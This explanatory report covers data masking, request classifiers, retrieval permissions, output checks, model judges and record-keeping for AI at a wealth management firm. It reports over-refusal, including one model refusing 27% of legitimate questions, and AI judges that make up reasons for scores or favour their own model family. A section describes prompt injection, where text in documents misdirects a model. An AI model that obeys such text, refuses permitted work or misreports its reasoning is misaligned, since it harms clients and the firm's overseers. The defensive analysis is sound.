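Masking can also remove a fact that the model needs. Suppose a client writes: "I was born on 14 March 1968 and want to retire at 60. How long have I got left to save? My account number is 40718823." If a filter removes every account number and date of birth, the model can do without the account number, but it can't answer without the date of birth. It may guess an age or write something general that looks like an answer. Replacing the date with "aged 58" would be better, because it allows a rough answer and identifies the client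 less precisely. For names, software can insert a placeholder and put the real name back in the finished letter, but this doesn't work for a fact the model has to use in a calculation.

Choosing which personal details to give a model is difficult to automate. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that current models detect personal data adequately but are much worse at judging which details a question requires, especially when the text mentions several people. A firm may do better to decide in advance which details each task needs.

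Testers measure a detector by its recall, the share of real cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Many researchers instead report precision, the share of flags that are correct. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), from Florida State University, tested a detector released by OpenAI on 32 collections of text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring sessions full of numbers. Presidio is a widely used open-source detector that relies heavily on patterns. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow, compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), from Cisco, compared the company's own detector with its rivals.

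| Test | Text | Detector | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala | English financial documents | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 49% | 36% of flags wrong |
| Uppala | Invented medical text | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 82% | 68% of flags wrong |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Maths tutoring | Presidio | Up to 78% | 75–77% of flags wrong |
| Vats and colleagues | Most sensitive data, 25 languages | Presidio | 7% | Not measured for this group |
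| Vats and colleagues | Most sensitive data, 25 languages | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74–77% | Not measured for this group |
| Hsu and Berlin | Card numbers, eight languages | Cisco's own | 98% | At most 0.1% of real conversations |
| Hsu and Berlin | Card numbers, eight languages | NVIDIA GLiNER | 69% | At most 0.1% of real conversations |

The result on financial documents is the most relevant to the wealth manager, and it is poor. OpenAI's detector identified formatted items such as account and card numbers precisely, but missed personal facts in running text, such as an employer's name or a description of someone's benefits. Meeting transcripts consist largely of such facts. The tutoring result suggests a different problem, because a detector that mistakes sums for identifiers could also mask fund prices and account balances.

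The most sensitive group in the ServiceNow test includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio's recall on this group was 7%, which is a strong argument against relying on patterns alone, even though the people who checked the labels often disagreed about which items belonged in the group. Sending everything to a large language model for masking catches more, but if that model belongs to an outside supplier, the firm has already sent out the data it wanted to hide.

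Hsu and Berlin's method is closest to what a firm needs. They adjusted each detector until it wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then compared recall. But they also defined what counted as personal data. When they scored the same results against one collection's original labels, their detector's recall for driving licence numbers fell from 91% to 31%. Their stricter definition is defensible, because many of the original labels marked numbers that nothing in the sentence identified as a licence. But when a buyer compares two suppliers' recall figures, the difference could come from how each supplier defines personal data.

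Even when each message is masked well, details from several messages can together identify a person. A client might mention her village on Monday, her job on Tuesday and her twins' ages on Wednesday. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk* (2026) points out that detectors which treat each message separately can't track how these details accumulate, and proposes one that keeps a running record for each person.

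### Requests outside the permitted purpose

Suppose the wealth manager also runs a website chatbot that may explain products but may not give advice. The chatbot should answer "What is a bond fund?" but not "Should I put my redundancy money into your bond fund?", which is a request for personal advice. The legal line between explanation and advice is often harder to place than in this example. A rule that blocked questions containing "should I" would block the request for advice, but it would also block "Should I bring my passport to the appointment?"

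Firms use a request classifier, a model that sorts each message into categories before the main model answers. Software can then pass the message to the main model, refuse it or send it to an adviser. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's assistant with two classification stages. The first screens for unsupported or harmful requests and privacy breaches, and the second identifies what the customer wants so that the right part of the system can handle it.

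General-purpose classifiers that flag unsafe inputs have done badly in finance. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg tested four of them in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), using 10,400 inputs from exercises in which staff tried to make financial AI systems misbehave. With their standard settings, the classifiers caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs, which included requests for investment advice and attempts to obtain confidential information. They wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of 649 ordinary business questions. When the researchers added the financial categories to the instructions, one classifier caught 35% of the unsafe inputs, up from 10%, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the ordinary questions, a rate few firms could accept in a chatbot.

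The choice of guardrail makes a large difference. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on material about financial crime and disinformation, and recall ranged from zero to 86%. A small IBM model had the highest recall, and its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. A Meta model had nearly the same recall, 83%, but almost half its flags were wrong.

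Training a classifier on financial rules seems to help it detect compliance risks. *FinGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82 to 96 out of 100 across eleven kinds of risk. Its classifier beat a much larger general model in every category, although its developers built the benchmark.

Advice that builds up gradually is harder to catch. A customer might ask about bond yields, then tax, then cautious investors, and get general answers that together amount to a recommendation. In *Between the Lines*, BlackRock researchers Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on conversations like this. A classifier given no examples caught 54% of the advice in five-turn conversations and 42% in ten-turn ones. With six worked examples in its instructions, it caught 83% and 84%. AI models wrote and labelled the conversations, so real ones may be harder to classify.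 The researchers concentrated on recall, the share of advice caught, because they consider missed advice worse than a false alarm, but recall doesn't show how many harmless conversations the classifier would interrupt.

A firm can also skip the separate classifier and instruct the main model to stick to its purpose. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models narrow jobs and then asked them plainly unrelated exam questions. Three of the larger models answered an average of 12% of these when they should have refused, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 to 30% for Llama-3.3. One Mistral model refused nearly every unrelated question but also refused 27% of the legitimate ones. Telling an exam question from a banking question is much easier than telling advice from information, so a model that fails this test is unlikely to manage the harder distinction.

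### What retrieval may fetch

The search that finds documents for a letter typically ranks them by how close their meaning is to the request, regardless of who is asking. An adviser's request about inheritance tax could therefore return the file of another adviser's client. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in systems that retrieve documents, identifies exposure to unauthorised staff as one of the two main ways these systems leak data. It suggests limiting access by role and redacting documents before they enter the search index.

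*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, would also check the user's relationship with the customer and the business purpose of the request. That would address the case of the adviser who looks up her neighbour, provided she has to state a purpose that someone can verify. It would log why the system allowed or refused each document, and which version it used.

Leaks depend heavily on when a system checks permissions. Many systems fetch the best-matching passages first and check permissions afterwards. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86% of queries. Firms can instead put the access rule inside the database, so that the search never returns forbidden records. In another test the survey cites, this reduced leaks between customers' data to zero across 1,000 queries.

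Some developers have asked a language model to enforce permissions instead, because this approach doesn't need carefully labelled documents. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy, so roughly one access decision in seven was wrong. A fixed rule is clearly better when the labels are correct, but the survey found that leaks return when they aren't, and some defences remained vulnerable when only 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

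If an adviser uses the assistant on a screen that her client can see, it could show him internal notes that she is entitled to read but he isn't. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system should use fixed rules to check the access rights of everyone in the conversation. Access rules can't prevent the assistant from mixing up documents that the user is allowed to see. For example, an adviser to a married couple can open both their files, and the assistant might still put details of the husband's private account into the wife's letter.

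### Text that misdirects the model

Documents and web pages can contain text that works as an instruction to the model, even if the user doesn't notice it. In its guidance, the JFSC calls this prompt injection and warns that it may cause a system to bypass controls or reveal information. This can happen because a language model receives all its input as text and cannot reliably separate commands from material it should only read.

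Firms treat text from outside, such as a client's email, as data. The software marks the email as something to summarise and instructs the model not to follow any directions in it. Because the model may follow them anyway, firms also restrict what the system can do after reading outside text. For example, a wealth manager's AI assistant could summarise the email but have no means of sending a reply, changing a bank account number or opening another client's file. Firms can also use input filters to screen for suspicious text, but the restrictions still limit what the system can do if a filter misses something.

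### Are the client data current and complete?

A request can pass every earlier check and still produce a bad letter if the facts attached to it are wrong. FINRA warns that inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions. The JFSC advises firms to validate the data going into AI systems and keep reference data, such as sanctions lists, up to date.

Most of these checks are simple rules. Before the wealth manager's assistant drafts a recommendation, the software could confirm that the file contains a risk questionnaire, that the client completed it within the past year, and that no newer version exists. It could also reject impossible values, such as a retirement date before the client's date of birth. If something is missing, the assistant should stop and ask the adviser instead of letting the model guess. The software should run these checks after masking, on the data the model will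 receive, because masking may remove information the checks require.

Rules like these catch missing, expired or impossible data, but not a recent, complete questionnaire that is no longer accurate because the client lost her job last week. A model can compare the questionnaire with the latest meeting transcript and flag contradictions, which would help if she mentioned losing her job in that meeting. Otherwise, the firm would have to talk to her to find out.

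### Is monitoring prompts a form of surveillance?

Software that masks data or classifies requests has to process what employees type, and many firms also let people read some of it. Prompts can reveal more about an employee than finished letters do. An adviser might ask the assistant to explain a product she is already supposed to understand, or to help her word a request for sick leave. If she expects her manager to read these prompts, she may stop asking, or ask on her own phone, where the firm has no controls.

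One argument for monitoring prompts is that regulated firms already review staff communications. A US broker must supervise its employees' business emails, and a prompt about a client's investments is hard to distinguish from an email about them. This justifies monitoring prompts about client work, but not reading an employee's prompt about sick leave.

Another reply is that staff want monitoring, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Smarsh survey that HRreview reported, nearly 70% said they would feel more confident using AI if their firm monitored and captured the AI's outputs. Smarsh sells monitoring systems. The question was also about outputs, so someone could agree and still object to a manager reading their prompts.

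The law in much of Europe limits how employers can monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, and criticised the national courts for not establishing whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Employers can therefore monitor staff, but a general ban on private use doesn't give them unlimited freedom to read employees' messages.

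A firm can apply the same tests to prompts. It can tell staff exactly what it records, have software screen prompts first, and show flagged prompts only to a few named reviewers. It can also bar managers from using prompts to judge performance, and limit how long it stores them, subject to its record-keeping duties. Some intrusion remains, because each false alarm may expose an innocent private message to a colleague. A less accurate detector therefore reduces staff privacy as well as taking up reviewers' time.

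## How do firms check what comes out?

A model can receive complete, up-to-date client data and still put the wrong figure in a letter. Firms therefore run automatic checks on the output too, usually in the seconds before an adviser sees it. Some checks use ordinary software to apply fixed rules, and others use a model to read the draft.

Suppose the wealth manager's assistant drafts this paragraph about a fictional fund, for a client with £40,000 in savings:

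> The Larkfield Bond Fund launched on 31 June 2015 and lends to 340 companies. It charges 0.65% a year, which is £320 on your £40,000. Its income is guaranteed to beat your savings account. If you change your mind, you will have your money back within four working days. The price may dip now and then, but patient investors have little to worry about. You told us that you are comfortable with some ups and downs.

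Every sentence has a fault. A current model would rarely do this badly, but the faults are of different kinds, and no single check finds them all.

### Fixed rules and recalculated figures

The simplest checks examine the form of the model's output. Software picks out items with a recognisable format, such as dates, percentages and account numbers, and compares each with a rule about what is possible or plausible. The launch date fails because June has only 30 days. A range rule could also reject an annual charge of 65% if none of the firm's funds charges more than 2%. But a launch date of 30 June 2015 would pass even if the fund launched in 2016, because the date is plausible.

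Software checks the charge by repeating the calculation. It identifies the figures and formula needed, takes the true values from the firm's records, and compares its answer with the one in the draft. A charge of 0.65% on £40,000 is £260, so the draft's figure of £320 fails the check.

It is hard to tell from a sentence which formula applies, even though the multiplication is trivial. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a checker for financial answers with a library of 47 formulas. The checker takes the numbers from tables in the source documents and accepts a figure within 0.5% of its own result, to allow for rounding. The paper reports that checkers which treat every claim alike miss 43% of calculation errors. A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by having software calculate the charge beforehand and insert it into the letter, so the model never does the arithmetic.

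Another rule searches for words. It flags the letter twice, once for containing "guaranteed", which is on the firm's list of prohibited promises, and once for omitting the standard risk warning. Searching for required text works well when the text is always the same. Searching for prohibited promises is less reliable. This rule would flag "returns are not guaranteed" and miss "you can't go wrong with this fund".

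### Comparing each claim with its source

A grounding check starts by splitting the draft into separate claims, because one part of a sentence can be right and another wrong. The first sentence of the draft makes two claims, one about the launch date and one about the number of companies. For each claim, software finds the most relevant passages in the source documents, and a model classifies them as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. According to its fact sheet, the fund lends to 140 companies, so the check flags the draft's "340" as contradicted.

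The firm then has to decide whether the system should show a flagged claim to the adviser, delete it, or have a model rewrite it from the source. Rewriting saves the adviser time but can add mistakes. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found a new error in 4.1% of them.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen without such a check. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused because it did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the airline's bereavement travel page, which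 gave the correct rule.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a regulated firm that blamed its chatbot for bad information would probably be held responsible too.

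A grounding check that compared the reply with the bereavement page would have found the contradiction. The other checks would probably have missed it, because 90 days is a plausible time limit and the reply contained no calculation or forbidden promise. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, so the reply may have been prewritten rather than generated by a language model. In that case, an employee could have caught the error by comparing the two texts once, before the chatbot went live.

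### Asking the model again

The wealth manager's grounding check passes the promise to return the client's money within four working days. The search attached two notices about withdrawals, an old one that gives four working days and a new one that gives ten. The check stops once it finds support for the claim in the old notice.

Software can expose the problem by asking the model the same question several times, such as "How long do withdrawals take?", and measuring how much the answers disagree. It can't simply compare wording, because "ten working days" and "two weeks" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The software then calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the answers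 spread across the groups:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six answers are "ten days" and the other four are "four days", it is 0.67. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. For longer text, the software first splits a passage into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer, so checking a whole letter can take dozens of extra requests to the model.

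Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. Random guessing would do so half the time, and a perfect method would always do so. Semantic entropy did so 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a method that ignored meaning. On a newer set of questions, *BEACON* (2026) found that semantic entropy alone reached only 60%, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 82%.

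Like the comparison of live outputs with tested ones, this method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that stayed the same across 15 repetitions from those that varied. Semantic entropy ranked the varying errors above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time, but did no better than guessing on the constant ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, asking again will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

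### Grading against a rubric

None of these checks reliably catches the remark that patient investors have little to worry about. It contains no figure or forbidden phrase, and it is closer to an opinion than to a fact that a document could confirm. To catch problems of tone and balance, firms use a model judge, a model that grades another model's output against a rubric, or set of written criteria.

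The firm first writes the criteria. Software then sends them to the judge with the draft and the source documents, and the judge returns a score for each criterion, usually with a reason. The draft would clearly fail a criterion such as "Does the draft describe possible losses as plainly as possible gains?" A vaguer criterion, such as "Is the letter helpful?", would leave the judge to apply a different standard each time.

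Drawing on their work validating AI applications for financial institutions, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that AI judges tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, polite or full of confident references, even when the references are invented. These judges may also favour text from models in their own family, and may make up reasons for a score. The researchers recommend separating factual checks from judgments of style and treating a judge's explanation as evidence that may be wrong.

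### Supported, correct and suitable

The last sentence of the draft passes every check. The client did tell the firm at a meeting last year that she was comfortable with some ups and downs, but she added that she would need £30,000 of the money next spring to buy a flat. The meeting summary recorded only the first remark, and the search attached the summary.

The sentence therefore has a source, and the model gives the same answer each time the software queries it. The judge compares the letter with the summary and finds that no need is missing. If the adviser doesn't remember the conversation, she may recommend a fund that could fall in value just before the client has to sell.

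The judge might catch this omission if it were given the full transcript and a criterion about needs the letter leaves out. It would still miss the omission if the client had mentioned the flat only in an unrecorded phone call.

The four-day withdrawal period has support but is incorrect, like a wrong date of birth copied from a client's file. A letter might explain that bond prices usually fall when interest rates rise, which is correct even if nothing in the file mentions it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which labelled 2,044 sentences from AI summaries, found that a reader could verify a substantial proportion of them only with outside knowledge. A firm has to decide whether its grounding check should flag such sentences. Flagging them will give advisers many warnings about harmless explanations, but leaving them unflagged will let some invented facts pass as general knowledge.

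A firm can't establish that a recommendation is suitable by checking a draft letter one sentence at a time, because the recommendation as a whole has to fit the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. A letter could have every figure right and still recommend the wrong fund for a client who needs most of her money in the spring.

### How often do models make mistakes?

The most widely cited error rates are out of date because they describe products from 2024. They come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools searched legal databases before answering, but between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The study showed that searching real documents does not stop a model from misreporting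 them.

Early results in finance were worse. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 Turbo, with document search, incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions about company filings. In their own tests, 15% to 22% of the claims made by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, contradicted the source or had no support in it. Their full system, which searched tables as well as text and rewrote claims that failed its checks, reduced this to between 4% and 5%.

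Models have since improved a great deal on at least one kind of mistake. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reported a test of 204 questions that asked models for a measure missing from a long document. The correct response was to say that it was missing. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, was right every time, GPT-5.5 was right 98% of the time, and the eighth-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 81% of the time. A model that never invents a missing figure can still copy the wrong row of a table or leave out a client's remark, so these scores don't give an error rate for advice letters.

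A model that scores well on one test may do badly on another. JurisTech, a software supplier, ran its own finance test and found that a model ranked second on a public hallucination test came last. Telling models to stay within the evidence improved some of them but made one less reliable. The wealth manager would learn more by having experienced advisers mark a few hundred of its own drafts.

### How accurate are grounding checks?

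Guo and colleagues compared several checkers on 1,200 financial answers. Three general-purpose checkers had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 73 and 77 out of 100, and the *FinGround* checker scored 91. The labels came from GPT-4o, which was also used to train the *FinGround* checker, but the checker's score was almost the same on 200 of the answers when three financial experts labelled them. It caught only 71% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value, so it might well pass a fund charge of 0.67% in place of 0.65%. About half its false alarms came from cautious words such as "approximately".

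A checker can score well while missing most unsupported answers. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested six kinds of checker on 755 answers about US company reports. One had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 but caught only 13 of the 242 unsupported answers. The score measured how accurately it identified supported answers, which made up 68% of the total, so a program that passed every answer would also have scored 0.81. The best checker, a large model acting as judge, scored 0.86, only 0.05 higher. Its results got much worse when the researchers added automatically extracted facts, some of them wrong, to the source text. AI researchers and engineers at the company that ran the study labelled the answers, so they may have missed errors that a finance expert would notice.

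Accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, created a collection of questions and answers about US company filings and found that ready-made models had severe difficulty spotting false answers in long documents. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used that collection to generate answers with particular kinds of error, then measured how many a model-based detector missed:

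| Kind of error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory requirement | 5% |
| Number | 7% |
| Date or period | 11% |
| Name of a company or other entity | 18% |
| Inference without support | 26% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38% |

The detector was best at catching errors that simpler rules can often catch, and worst at those that need a careful reader. It also missed more of the answers that differed most from the correct text, so it may miss errors that look blatant to a person. Its overall accuracy of 80% is not very informative, because about nine in ten test answers were false and flagging every answer would have scored 89%.

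Chen and colleagues then redesigned the detector and raised its accuracy to 96%. They now instructed it to compare each answer with the correct one, which a firm doesn't have when it checks a live letter.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Researchers usually test a judge by giving people the same material and counting how often they agree with it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) did this with sentences from AI summaries. *Fund2Persona* (2026) recruited five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience to compare financial texts. *AppellateGen* (2026) had legal experts review a judge's grading of AI-written appeal rulings. It measured agreement partly with kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

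| Test | Judge's task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Averaging Bias* | Decide whether 492 sentences had support | One annotator per summary | Best judge disagreed on 10–14%, weakest on up to 29% |
| *Fund2Persona* | Choose the better of two pieces of personal financial advice | 15 | 79% agreement (chance: 50%) |
| *Fund2Persona* | Choose the best investment commentary | 15 | 53% agreement (chance: 20%) |
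| *AppellateGen* | Grade rulings in 50 cases | Four legal experts | Kappa of 0.45; correlations of 0.45–0.77 |

The judges clearly did better than chance, but a firm couldn't let any of them replace an adviser. In the personal advice test, which was the closest to the wealth manager's work, the judge and the person disagreed roughly one time in five. The judges also only had to choose the better of two texts, and the better of two letters may still be unfit to send. *AppellateGen* calls its kappa substantial, although 0.45 usually counts as moderate. Legal grading went worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), where a model's marks on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

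Some of these judges were small open models, so a firm that pays for one of the strongest current models may get better agreement. Some disagreement will remain even then, because experienced advisers disagree with one another about tone and balance.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of errors. If they do so independently, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do.

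Language models learn from similar text, so they make the same errors more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the wealth manager's drafting model wrote in a letter that bond funds can't lose money, and the judge would have made the same error, the judge would pass the letter.

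The overlap in models' mistakes may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 open models assessed the same statements and wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones. The paper's authors suspect that the overlap is greater when one model judges text that another has written.

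However, when one model in the study by Tan and colleagues kept repeating a wrong answer, a larger model from another company consistently gave the same wrong answer in only 9.6% of cases. The findings are compatible, because two models may rarely produce the same falsehood on their own but both accept it when it appears in their input.

A firm can reduce the overlap by choosing a judge from a different supplier, but changing the type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster models sold for making decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Fixed rules, such as recalculating a charge or checking a date, don't depend on what a model learned in training, so they are worth using wherever they can perform the check.

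### Testing a judge against human labels

Before relying on a judge, a firm can have experienced advisers label a set of real drafts, then compare their labels with the judge's. The advisers should label the drafts before seeing the judge's verdicts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw the machine's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong, so labels collected that way would mostly measure how persuasive the judge's verdicts are.

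The firm also needs to set some labelled drafts aside, because if staff keep rewording the rubric until the judge gets every example right, its score on those examples won't predict how well it will do on new letters. Staff should report results for each kind of error, because a judge that catches every missing risk warning but no misleading reassurance could still have a good average. Payzun and colleagues advise firms to keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, have experts periodically check its scores, and send cases to an expert when several judges disagree instead of averaging the scores.

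Statistical methods can reduce the number of human labels a firm needs by using a small number of them to correct a large number of machine labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge, the model that produces the machine labels, is no more accurate than the model it grades. A firm that would otherwise need 1,000 human-labelled letters to estimate its error rate would still need at least 500. This limit could easily apply to a firm that drafts with the strongest model available and uses a cheaper one as the judge.

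The labels also go out of date. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, because the overlap between their errors differs from pair to pair. So when the supplier replaces the drafting model, the wealth manager has to test its judge again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

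## What records must a firm keep, and what can it learn from its AI supplier?

A change of model also makes old letters harder to explain. Suppose the wealth manager sends a client a letter in October 2026 recommending a bond fund, and a year later the client complains that it ignored her plan to buy a flat. By then the supplier may have withdrawn the model that drafted the letter, and the firm may have rewritten the standing instructions. Whoever investigates the complaint will depend on the trace the firm stored when the letter was drafted.

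### What a trace contains

A shortened, fictional trace for that letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and purpose | Adviser 12, recommendation letter to client 2291, 12 October 2026, 10:42 |
| Request | "Draft a letter recommending the Larkfield Bond Fund for her £40,000" |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, full text |
| Retrieved passages | Summary of last year's meeting, risk questionnaire, fund fact sheet, two notices on withdrawals; full text and date of each |
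| Model | Exact version and settings |
| Raw output | First draft, full text |
| Check results | Impossible launch date; charge should be £260, not £320; number of companies contradicted; "guaranteed" flagged; model judge found no client need missing |
| Reviewer | Adviser 12 opened the draft at 10:44 and accepted it at 10:53; opened the fact sheet but not the meeting transcript |
| Edits | Corrected the date and both figures, removed the guarantee |
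| Reason for accepting | "Client wants a better return than cash and accepts some risk" |
| What the client received | Final letter, emailed at 11:05 |

The investigator can see that the meeting summary the model received doesn't mention the flat. The summary's own trace includes the full transcript, in which the client does mention it. So the error arose when the model summarised the meeting, and the adviser, who never opened the transcript, didn't catch it. The request and the final letter alone would not have shown how the error happened.

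The trace must include the text of each source because staff may edit or replace a document after the model has used it. If the firm masked personal data, the trace should contain the masked version, since that is what the model received. The firm should also keep drafts that advisers reject, at least for a while, because they show what the model tends to get wrong.

### Why running the prompt again is no substitute

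A firm can't reliably recreate a letter by keeping the adviser's request and running it again when someone complains. The request is one line of a much longer input, and the search would attach the current versions of the questionnaire and fact sheet. Even the complete original input may produce a different letter. Developers can often turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words, but small differences in how the supplier's computers process a request can still change the text. If the supplier has retired the model, the firm can't rerun the request at all.

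Asking the model why it wrote the letter doesn't help either. It has no memory of the task, so its answer is new text that may be plausible but wrong.

Rerunning is more useful when the firm has a full trace. If staff give the same model the stored transcript 50 times and 20 of the summaries leave out the flat, other clients' summaries probably have similar gaps, and the firm should look for them. If only one summary leaves it out, the original omission may have been chance, but a fault that occurs once in 50 meetings would still affect many clients at a large firm.

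### How long firms must keep records

Firms mostly have to work out for themselves which parts of a trace the record-keeping rules cover.

| Who and which rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers: SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications, including internal memos | Three years |
| US brokers: FINRA Rule 4511 | Records under FINRA's rules that have no other set period | Six years |
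| US investment advisers: SEC Rule 204-2 | A long list, including written communications about advice | Five years |
| UK investment firms: FCA rules | Investment services and transactions | Usually five years |
| EU investment firms: MiFID II | Client orders, including recorded calls and messages | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| EU users of high-risk AI: AI Act, Article 26 | The system's automatic logs | Six months |

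Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that tracks every change and can restore the original. EU investment firms must keep records that let a regulator reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see what a record contained before anyone corrected it. A trace that saves both the raw draft and the adviser's edits fits these requirements well.

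The FCA requires firms to keep enough records for it to check whether they followed its rules. The wealth manager has reason to keep its traces longer than five years, because UK clients can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically. Article 26 requires the deploying firm to keep the logs it controls, and financial institutions must store them with the records they already keep under financial services law. These logs may contain much less than a full trace, because Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system but doesn't require the full text of every input.

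### When prompts and meeting notes count as records

Record-keeping requirements are easiest to apply to a chatbot's answers to clients. FINRA treats these answers as the firm's own communications, and the law firm Covington notes that each category of communication has its own review and retention requirements.

Prompts are harder to classify. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications "relating to its business as such", and neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether that covers an employee's exchange with an AI model. Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*. One argument against coverage is that a prompt is a command to software, like a database search or a spreadsheet formula, which brokers don't normally have to keep. Another is that many prompts concern matters like compliance procedures, which are arguably not the firm's business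 "as such".

On the other side, an exchange with a model can, like an internal memo, show what an employee knew, what she asked and how she reached a decision. Diamond and Sheridan also mention an argument that a prompt is indirectly a message to the supplier's staff, who may read some prompts. That argument seems weak, because by the same reasoning a spreadsheet saved on a cloud company's computers would be a message to that company.

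The comparison with a memo is the most convincing argument, at least for prompts that describe a client's circumstances. The argument about "business as such" has lost some force. FINRA has acknowledged that the phrase has no definition, in a question that *Robert Cruz Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-07* quotes and answers. But in February 2026 a brokerage called Arete failed to persuade a federal court that the phrase was too vague to enforce or that some of its staff's text messages fell outside it.

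Firms are increasingly keeping these exchanges anyway. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) advises brokers to treat any AI exchange tied to customer information as a record by default. Diamond and Sheridan doubt the SEC's current leadership would seek large penalties over missing prompts, but warn that a later administration might.

AI meeting tools can turn one recording into a transcript, a summary and an email, not all of which may be required records. For US investment advisers, Rule 204-2 defines a record to include "transcribed information of any type". Some commentators think an unsent transcript is probably not a required record. The law firm Cooley argues that it can be, if it is the only or most complete record of something the rule requires the firm to document. For example, a new firm that carries out its annual compliance review on a single call and writes nothing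 else down might need to keep the transcript, while a large firm with a formal written review probably wouldn't.

Emailing a client a transcript about investment advice makes it a written communication that the firm must keep. In InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026), the compliance consultant Leila Shaver warns that notetaking tools may send summaries automatically, before anyone at the firm has read them.

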